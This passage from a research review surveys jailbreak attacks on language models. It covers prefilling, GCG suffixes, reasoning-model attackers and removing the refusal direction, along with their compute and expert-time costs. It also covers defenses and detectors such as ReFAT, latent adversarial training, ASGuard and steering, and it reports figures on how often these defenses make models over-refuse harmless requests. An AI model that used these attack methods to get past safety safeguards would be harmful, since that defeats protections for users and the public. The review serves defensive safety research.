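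The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests, but a request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer. The rate isn't the chance that a given attacker will break a given model. With the results of all four attackers combined, the success rate was 2.86% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 61.43% against GPT-4o and 90% against DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%, partly because it often revealed its strategy to the target.

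When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly as a control, the most vulnerable target gave the most harmful kind of answer only 4.28% of the time, which supports the claim that the conversations made the difference. But a conversation gives an attacker more chances than a single message, so the control doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of extra tries. The researchers argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their simple set-up supports this, although they don't estimate a cost per success.

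Attackers don't necessarily need a large model. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated) describes attacker models with only 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Training requires extra resources upfront, but an attacker can reuse the trained model for many requests.

Prefilling, a simpler attack, supplies the beginning of the model's reply. *Saffron-1* (2025) reports that Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to reach a 100% success rate on Claude 3 and 3.5, models from 2024. Interpretability researchers later explained why prefilling works, but the attack didn't depend on their explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also developed an adaptive search that starts from prepared prompts and suffixes, so counting only its compute would leave out the work of preparing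 them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on a larger scale, against 12 published defenses. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing for each defense the methods they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers introducing those defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

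Their results are weak evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all and deliberately put no tight limit on compute. Most of the defenses were also meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and some attacks used information beyond the model's replies, such as a filter's confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack can be roughly compared with IRIS, which uses interpretability. Against a model hardened with circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request, while IRIS succeeded on 25% with one suffix and 65% with 50. But the reinforcement-learning attack could adapt to the hardened model, whereas the IRIS suffixes came from the ordinary Llama 3, so the difference may be due more to adaptation and extra effort than to the use of interpretability.

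Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who were well placed to use a model's internals if that were the easiest method. This is only indirect evidence about interpretability, because they didn't test an attack guided by the refusal direction. The gradient attack also worked well against one defense that adds protective text to the prompt, succeeding 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

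People were still the strongest attackers. On a selected group of tests, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so the human result reflects a large combined effort rather than the skill of a typical attacker.

### Comparing the cost in compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares white-box and black-box attacks by estimating the FLOPs each required, including those used by the target, the judge and any second model. The table shows the average compute per request, in trillions of FLOPs, when an attack had succeeded on half of 200 requests.

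| Target | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |

GCG cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much as rewriting and 13 to 20 times as much as templates. Nasr and colleagues note that the original method tests 512 candidate changes in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short suffix.

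But Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed GCG at most ten steps. It still broke half the requests, which suggests that the models were easy targets or the judge was lenient. The efficiency ratios could be quite different with a stricter judge or a more resistant model.

A search guided by findings about refusal would have to use about a tenth of the resources GCG uses to compete with rewriting on Qwen2.5 7B, and less than a seventeenth to compete with templates. The GCG figures don't measure the benefit of interpretability, because GCG doesn't use those findings.

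Winninger and colleagues' probe-guided attack may come close to the first of these, since even its slowest search was about nine times faster than the quickest GCG run. But they measured elapsed time on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and didn't include a black-box attack. The speedup might not carry over to larger models.

Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Part of that 20-fold increase would probably also apply to an attack that keeps GCG's search and changes only the target.

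Safety training can also change the ranking. On Qwen3 4B, GCG never reached a 50% success rate within its compute budget, but on a version with additional safety training it did so with 189 trillion FLOPs. The same training raised the compute that rewriting needed from 31 to 45 trillion FLOPs. Training against attacks written in ordinary language may leave a model more vulnerable to optimized suffixes and make methods that produce them more valuable.

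To attack a closed model, the suffix also has to transfer. Ehghaghi and colleagues made GCG suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. Success levelled off at about 15% despite more searching on the small model. No amount of compute would have achieved a higher rate, so a compute ratio can't be calculated above that level. An internal target that improves transfer, as IRIS's seems to, could therefore help an attacker more than one that only speeds up the search.

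*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of interpretability. It compared an attack that alters the model's internal activity with prompt-only attacks on Llama 2 7B, protected by six defenses. The internal attack needed a similar number of FLOPs per success, or fewer. But it requires control of the running model, so its advantage could come from that access rather than from a better understanding of refusal.

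The comparison also depends on how many requests an attacker has. A universal suffix takes a lot of work to make but little to use, while rewriting has almost no upfront cost but requires new work for each request. If making the suffix costs F, using it costs c₁ per request and rewriting costs c₀ per request, the suffix becomes cheaper after

n = F / (c₀ − c₁)

requests, assuming that both attacks work equally often. If F is 1,000, c₁ is 1 and c₀ is 5, that happens after 250 requests. An attacker with one request would do better to rewrite it, and one with thousands might prefer the suffix, unless the developer blocks it first. He and colleagues point out that repeated harmful requests can lead to usage limits or a suspended account, so calls to the target may be the scarcest resource of all.

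### How long does an expert need?

Expert time may be the main resource needed to attack well-defended systems. AISI reported a 40-fold increase in the time needed to jailbreak models for biological misuse requests, but this compares two different tasks. Attacking the earlier model took 10 minutes and involved finding and applying a public jailbreak, while attacking the later one took at least 7 hours and involved developing a new jailbreak. Much of the difference could therefore reflect whether a public jailbreak still worked. The comparison also shows how much time an attacker can save by reusing someone else's jailbreak.

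Davies, who leads the AISI team that does this testing, calls time a "pretty rough metric". He reports about 5 hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts.

The times haven't risen steadily since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

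Anthropic's tests of its classifiers can't be compared directly with these times. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the newer system, no attack obtained answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Because those hours are a total across all testers and include no full success, they can't be used to estimate how long one would take. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against an earlier version.

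Automation may reduce the need for expert time even in attacks on safety classifiers. A technique AISI announced in February 2026 produces universal jailbreaks using only information about whether the system blocks an input. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. An attacker with this method would not need an open model's refusal direction to get past the classifiers.

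None of these times measures how much interpretability would help an expert. AISI hasn't published a comparison between testers who used findings about a model's internals and equally skilled testers who didn't.

### The missing comparison

Akar, Cakar et al., and Huang et al. tested the refusal direction, but not against the strongest black-box attacks. He et al. and Ehghaghi et al. compared attacks on equal budgets, but none of those attacks used the refusal direction. None of these studies compares a refusal-guided attack with the best black-box attack on an equal budget.

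On present evidence, black-box search is the better option for most people attacking a closed model. It has achieved high success rates on newer models, doesn't require a suitable open model, and improves as language models get better at planning and persuasion. The main uncertainty is whether anyone has fairly tested refusal-guided attacks on those newer models.

A fair test would run four attacks on the same closed model:

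- the best available black-box attack
- a suffix search on an open model with its usual target
- the same search with a refusal penalty
- the same search with a penalty on a random direction

The random direction matters because any extra penalty might help by making the search explore more widely. If a random direction worked as well as the refusal direction, the gain wouldn't come from understanding refusal. Comparing the refusal-guided search with the ordinary one would show how much the finding adds to that kind of attack, and comparing it with the black-box attack would show whether an attacker has any reason to use it.

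All four would face the same new requests and the same judge, and people would check a sample of the replies. They would also have the same limits on calls, compute and researchers' tuning time, and the resources used to make suffixes would count toward those limits. The researchers would repeat each search several times and report success at every budget, which would give both the extra success at a given budget and the ratio of the budgets needed for the same success.

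The test would also need many more than 50 requests. At success rates of 76% and 56%, narrowing the interval from 18 points either side to 5 would take about 660 independent requests per attack. Using the same requests for each attack could reduce that number, since the attacks would probably succeed on many of the same ones.

A second experiment could measure how much human time interpretability saves. Researchers would randomly assign experts of similar skill to two groups and give both the same automated tools, but give only one group interpretability findings and an open model to study. They would then compare how long each group took to find a universal jailbreak. Some experts would probably not find one by the deadline, and the analysis would have to count their time as a minimum rather than leave them out. A developer or a body such as AISI could run this experiment on a system with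 all its safeguards in place, where saving a few hours of expert work might matter more than a higher success rate on an old model.

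## Can the same findings be used to train models that are harder to jailbreak?

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model as it trains and teaches it to refuse anyway. One way to do this is to search for adversarial suffixes during training, but the search has to keep running because the model changes at every step. One such method, R2D2, trains on a changing pool of GCG suffixes. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that each R2D2 training step takes 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model) and 6 backward passes (gradient computations), while ordinary refusal training takes one of each.

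The findings about refusal suggest that developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks without using jailbreak prompts. If many jailbreaks change a model's activations in similar ways, developers can make those changes directly during training. The altered activations don't have to match those produced by any real prompt. A model that learns to refuse under these conditions should also be more likely to refuse when a prompt changes its activations in a similar way.

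### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu and colleagues first checked whether such a simulation would be realistic. They attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, AutoDAN, hand-written templates and PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request. All four attacks tended to move activations away from refusal. When the researchers reset activity along the refusal direction to its average for the unaltered requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that different jailbreaks have similar effects.

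They also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make. Their evidence is that removing the direction they computed from late layers did more damage than removing most of 99 random directions. That is a weak test, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to anything that affects refusal, and a proper search could find a much more damaging change.

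Their method, ReFAT, adds one step to ordinary fine-tuning. For some of the harmful requests, the training program removes the refusal direction from the activations, then adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely anyway. The direction moves as the model learns, so the program recomputes it every few steps from a small sample of harmful and harmless requests. Training minimizes the average of

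−p × log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
− (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful request)
− log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

where p is the share of harmful requests that get the treatment. The top line penalizes a model that can refuse only with the help of that one direction, and the bottom line keeps it useful. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

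ReFAT takes little compute because it involves no search. Recomputing the direction adds a few forward passes, which brings the average to 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per step. R2D2 needs about a thousand times as many passes in total.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with refusal training on the same data, which isolates the effect of removing the direction. The table shows success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. Each cell gives the rate for the original model, then after refusal training, then after ReFAT.

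| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3% | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6% | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5% | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8% | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9% | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5% | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5% |
| Hand-written templates | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5% | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5% | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4% | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1% | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8% |

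Refusal training alone barely changed GCG's success rate, while ReFAT cut it by half to four-fifths. Against hand-written templates, most of the improvement, and all of it on Gemma, came from the extra refusal data.

The measured side effects were small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than a point. When given harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama and Gemma answered about as many as before, while Mistral answered 88.4%, down from 92.4%. However, the 100 requests in this test came from a collection called XSTest, and the training data included 150 others from the same collection, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often than they did here.

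In two published examples, the trained Llama model still opened in a friendly tone when the researchers removed the refusal direction, but then declined the request. Standard safety training mostly fails to teach models to recover in this way. The GCG suffixes that still worked often made the model respond in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction they used in training was too narrow, because they had computed it from more conventional English requests.

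None of the five attacks was fully adaptive. GCG and PAIR ran with their default settings. Removing the refusal direction requires access to the weights, but ReFAT trains the model against that attack. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, so an attacker who knew about ReFAT could try removing others.

### Searching for the most damaging change

Latent adversarial training uses gradients to search for a harmful change to the activations at each training step, so it doesn't assume that the refusal direction is the weak point. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed it for failures that a developer hasn't anticipated. They used it to remove trojans (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training.

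Casper and colleagues' version looks for any change that makes the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific aim. For each harmful request, it looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

log P(harmful answer | request, activations + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε

Training then makes the model more likely to refuse while δ is in place. The limit ε matters because unlimited changes to a model's internal vectors can make it produce almost anything.

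They tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, together with similar perturbations to the input vectors. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

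Refusal training accounted for most of the protection in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, except against PAIR. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it gave almost no protection against GCG on the same model. One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model away from harmful answers, while Yu and colleagues trained it only towards refusals. The Llama 3 experiment also doesn't separate the effects of perturbing activations and perturbing the input vectors.

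The perturbations lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Training with them took about nine times as much compute as refusal training, but R2D2 took more than 700 times as much as that.

Yu and colleagues later attacked the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time and GCG 9.1%, several times the rates in the table. The two teams used different requests and judges, and Sheshadri and colleagues thought their own judge was, if anything, too quick to report success. Their model resisted GCG somewhat better than Yu and colleagues' own model did, but resisted PAIR somewhat less well. Sheshadri and colleagues also found jailbreaks by hand, though they describe this as relatively difficult.

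### Circuit breakers and repairs to attention heads

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer instead of the decision to refuse. The training makes the activations behind harmful text roughly perpendicular to the original ones, so the model can't continue the answer. It needs examples of harmful text but no simulated attacks.

Schwinn and Geisler later broke models with circuit breakers through their input vectors, and Nasr and colleagues did so with text.

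Models that refuse a request often answer when someone rephrases it as a question about the past. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, compared circuit breakers with a more targeted repair for this weakness. They found which attention heads were active in successful attacks of this kind but not in failed ones. Switching those heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.

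ASGuard, their defense, rescales the heads instead of switching them off. If h is a head's output, the method learns a vector s and replaces h with

h′ = (s₁h₁, s₂h₂, …, sₙhₙ)

so that each entry grows or shrinks separately. With this scaling in place, the researchers fine-tuned the rest of the model to refuse, then took the scaling away. The idea is that the model has to learn a way of refusing that doesn't run through the vulnerable heads. When they traced the heads again in Llama 3.1 8B, only one of the original group still stood out.

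The table shows the past-tense attack's success rate and the share of harmless requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult test of over-refusal.

| Model | Success, original | Circuit breakers | ASGuard | Harmless refused, original | Circuit breakers | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0% | 8% | 28.9% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 47% | 8% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 70.5% |
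| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 36% | 19% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 20% | 9% | 43.5% | 43.1% | 69.2% |

Park and colleagues describe ASGuard as surgical, and MMLU scores did stay within 0.2 points of the original. But over-refusal more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen. The Llama model with circuit breakers did worse still, refusing 85.1% of toxic requests and 84.8% of harmless ones, so its perfect score against the attack came with almost no ability to distinguish between them. Park and colleagues trained these circuit breakers themselves, on past-tense prompts, so the results are weak evidence about the original version.

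Comparing ASGuard with plain fine-tuning is one way to judge whether targeting the heads helped. On Llama, fine-tuning with 5% refusals in the data resulted in a 21% attack success rate and 50.8% over-refusal, while 30% refusals gave 3% and 80.3%. Linear interpolation between those results predicts about 72% over-refusal at an attack success rate of 8%, the rate under ASGuard. ASGuard's actual over-refusal was slightly lower, at 66.8%. The same estimate gives 88% for Qwen and 89% for OLMo, both about 20 points above ASGuard's over-refusal. The comparison is rough because it relies on two fine-tuning results per model, but ASGuard does seem to get more protection for a given amount of over-refusal.

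The repaired Llama model also became more resistant to attacks it hadn't trained on. Success rates fell from 15% to 1% for GCG and from 30% to 15% for an attack that translates requests into formal logic. The repair may have made the refusal mechanism sturdier, or the model may just be refusing too much, since it refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless requests. The training and test prompts for the past-tense attack came from the same collection of 100 harmful requests, and neither that attack nor GCG was designed to defeat the repair.

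### Varying how refusals begin

Chat models open most of their refusals with one or two stock phrases. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain why removing a single direction suppresses refusal so well. If all the refusals in the training data start with the same word, they all push the activations in much the same way, and refusal becomes concentrated in one direction.

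Labunets measures the concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors makes serious use of. If the set has strength σ₁ along its main direction, σ₂ along the next, and so on, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Squared strengths of 9, 1 and 0 give a stable rank of about 1.1, and three equal strengths give 3. For the opening words of refusals, the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same word, 2 if half start with the most common word, and 16 if 16 opening words are equally common.

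The activations don't spread out nearly that much. In OLMo-2 1B, the only model in the study, the refusal-related activations had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, though it rose with the variety of refusal openings. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that started with between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the copies at the point where they refused about 60% of the questions. Copies with more varied openings lost fewer refusals when he removed the refusal direction.

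During training, the refusal rate fell by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, that is 22 lost refusals versus 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The trend across all five levels of variety is better evidence than this comparison.

These experiments favored the attacker in that Labunets computed the direction from the same questions he then attacked. But he removed only one direction, which limited the attack. If refusal is spread over three directions, the attacker can try to remove all three, and Wollschläger and colleagues had some success with this on Gemma 2. Labunets leaves such attacks for later work and thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defense. The experiment also can't measure the effect on over-refusal, because the model was being trained to refuse harmless questions.

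Even so, the idea is attractive because it costs almost nothing. A developer would only have to rewrite the refusals in the training data.

### Turning refusal up while the model runs

Defenders can also strengthen refusal while a model is in use, without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active in a single refusal, tested which ones raised refusal rates, and held the best one at a fixed high value for every prompt.

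| Measure | No change | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Safety system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

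The steered model got more benchmark questions wrong in every subject, even though it never refused one. On multiple-choice questions, it chose option C disproportionately often. Some scores fell even further when the researchers instead amplified a feature related to philosophy. The damage therefore seems to come from holding a feature at an unnatural value rather than from a special link between refusal and intelligence.

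A system prompt telling the model to consider safety worked better than steering against the multi-turn attacks and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Steering worked better on single unsafe requests but lowered the benchmark scores much more. Steering also raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, while lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most ordinary users unaffected. The multi-turn attacks adjusted to the model's replies, but nobody designed them to defeat the steering.

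### What remains when the attacker has the weights

Anyone who runs the model can switch off steering. They can also switch off Ben-Tov and colleagues' mitigation, which weakens a suffix's influence during use. Defenses trained into the weights are harder to remove, but how much harder depends on the method.

Latent adversarial training offers little protection against steering. Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Sheshadri and colleagues' released model, and the attack succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original Llama 3. Mishra and colleagues found that steering worked on a Llama 3 8B model with this kind of training almost as often as on the original. This may be partly because the training limits the size of the perturbation, and an attacker with the weights doesn't have to stay within that limit.

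ReFAT did much better on this test, with attacks succeeding 10% to 21% of the time. Removing the refusal direction became popular with hobbyists largely because it is easy. If training like ReFAT stopped it from working on new models, they would need a method that takes more effort.

Fine-tuning is one such method, and none of the attacks described here on ReFAT, latent adversarial training or ASGuard used it. In work on unlearning, Che and colleagues undid leading methods with a few steps of fine-tuning, and tampering restored nearly all the knowledge that the technique behind circuit breakers had seemed to remove. Refusal is probably no harder to undo, because the model already has the knowledge and fine-tuning only has to make it answer.

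This weakness matters less for a closed model, because outsiders can send it only text. All three kinds of training lowered the success rate of most text attacks.

### Is the loss of usefulness unavoidable?

The studies disagree about how much these defenses reduce a model's usefulness, partly because they measure it differently. Llama 3 8B refused under 3% of XSTest's harmless requests before any extra training, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B refused 28.9% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. So although ReFAT reduced usefulness only a little on the easier test and ASGuard reduced it a lot on the harder one, these results don't show that ReFAT preserves usefulness better.

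Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue that some of the conflict comes from the architecture of language models. Their argument concerns small changes to the vectors that enter the model. Let g be the gradient that shows which changes push the model from refusing towards answering. Some of those changes also affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. Call that part of the gradient P(g). What remains is the escape direction:

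R = g − P(g)

Suppose that g is (3, 4) and that perceived harm depends only on the first number. Then P(g) is (3, 0) and R is (0, 4). An attacker who increases the second number makes an answer more likely without changing perceived harm. R is zero only if refusal depends on perceived harm alone. There is reason to doubt that it does, because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals in the models researchers have examined.

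Chen and colleagues prove that R is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some come from attention and the MLPs, which training can shape flexibly. The other three come from normalization (a step that rescales activations), the connections that carry each vector forward between layers, and any mismatch between the refusal signal and the harm signal at the end. These three vanish only under special conditions; otherwise, attention and the MLPs have to cancel them out.

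The trade-off follows from a fact about analytic functions, the functions that a power series can describe around every point. If two of them agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere on the connected domain they share. So if attention and the MLPs cancel the escape directions exactly for a region of harmful inputs, that determines what they do for harmless inputs too. If good answers to harmless requests require different behavior, no setting of the weights can give both those answers and exact cancellation.

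The proof assumes that the two requirements differ, and it applies only to exact cancellation. An analytic function can be almost zero in one region and large in another. For example, e^x is about 0.000000002 at x = −20 and about 7.4 at x = 2. A model could therefore, in principle, have escape directions too weak for any attacker to use and still be helpful. The theorem does not quantify what achieving this would take. It also does not cover filters outside the model, or whether real text can move the inputs along an escape direction.

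Chen and colleagues also examined successful jailbreaks from five attacks on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They gradually moved the vector for each harmful prompt towards the vector for its jailbreak version, and found that escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering. This result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strong test of it. They represented perceived harm by a single direction, taken from the original prompt, so almost any effect of the added words would count as escape.

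These findings are a reason to train models by weakening escape directions around harmful inputs, instead of by collecting finished jailbreaks. ReFAT and latent adversarial training already do something close to this, and their results suggest that a model can become considerably more resistant to jailbreaks before it loses much general ability. The effect on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is less certain.

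### From experiments to deployed models

Researchers tried all of these defenses on open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues worked at Meta, which develops Llama, but they applied ReFAT to copies of finished models, not as part of Meta's own training. Sheshadri and colleagues released their hardened models publicly. O'Brien's team, most of them at Microsoft, concluded that researchers need to understand and reduce the side effects of feature steering before it is ready for practical use.

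It is hard for outsiders to judge how widely developers have adopted these methods, because developers rarely publish their full recipes for safety training. A closed model's resistance to jailbreaks could come from adversarial training on activations, better refusal data or a separate filter, and a user who receives a refusal usually can't tell which.

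## Can internal activity reveal a jailbreak attempt?

A developer can monitor a model's activations for signs of an attack instead of changing the model. Models often still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak gets them to answer it, as Kwon found with prefilled replies. A detector that reads this signal could flag the request even when the model complies.

### From activations to a decision

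To build a detector, researchers record a model's activations on harmful and harmless conversations and train a probe to distinguish the two. They then choose a threshold score above which the system flags a conversation.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers often decide how many false alarms they can accept and set the threshold to match. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) instead gave each kind of error a weight when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A one-point rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. False alarms on legitimate security questions, which are much rarer than ordinary traffic, counted for far less.

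The detector also has to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Suppose the threshold is 0, and 20 consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token prompt score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is (20 × 5 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.88, so the prompt passes. If the detector instead used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, the score would be 5 and it would flag the prompt.

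In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The probe they selected, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch, missed 3%. However, a long harmless text has more places where a high score can occur. One design that relied on the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

### Why false alarms matter so much

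Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million requests would include 100 attacks, of which it would catch 95. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about one flag in a hundred would be an attack. In general,

share of flags that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

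| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught per million requests | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of flagged requests that are attacks, which would still be about 1% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A second check on the flagged requests helps much more. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

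Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 harmless requests and get no false alarms.

### Detectors built on findings about refusal

Adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of refusal earlier in the prompt. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a key word was harmful. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and recorded which copies made the model refuse. The effect was strong at the key word and the tokens just after it, and weaker towards the end.

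A suffix can't change activations at tokens that come before it, so these earlier signals should remain. Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, that checks activations at every token across a range of layers and keeps the strongest matches to patterns it has learned. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, leaving out those marked as jailbreaks. For testing, they set the threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound harmful. Each cell below gives the detection rate for an ordinary linear probe, then for SALO.

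| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.0 / 99.0% | 98.7 / 99.0% | 93.4 / 98.3% |
| Supplied opening | 96.5 / 99.4% | 68.1 / 99.4% | 87.3 / 98.8% |
| GCG | 82.9 / 88.3% | 71.0 / 96.5% | 64.2 / 85.4% |
| AutoDAN | 99.2 / 98.8% | 32.0 / 98.8% | 98.8 / 100% |

SALO did much better than the linear probe on Mistral, but only slightly better on Qwen. A simple filter for improbable text, which doesn't read activations, caught every GCG prompt but only 0% to 67% of AutoDAN's more natural prompts. SALO's main advantage is therefore that it works against several kinds of attack.

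Hu and colleagues' method depended on keeping the strongest signal. When they averaged the signals instead, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero. Averaging had also failed on the long prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the detector caught 95% of attacks, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for every attack it caught. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms in practice because XSTest is deliberately difficult, but they don't report a rate for ordinary traffic. SALO also depends on the model recognizing the harm, so requests disguised as coding tasks would be a harder test. Such requests produced only a weak harm signal in Chua and colleagues' experiments.

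In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, that could reproduce the agreeable opening of a jailbroken reply. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components. They switched the circuit off while the model chose its first token, then let the full model write the rest. If the reply turns into a refusal, the prompt may have been a jailbreak.

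With the circuit off, the model refused 80% of jailbreak prompts in a general set and 48% in a set about hacking and theft. With a random first token instead, it refused 30% and 28%. The circuit therefore matters, but part of the effect comes from simply disrupting the opening.

The experiment included no harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown and this isn't yet a working detector. Without the circuit, the model also tended to begin every reply in the same repetitive way, so it might refuse many harmless requests too.

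### What made a rebuilt detector sturdier

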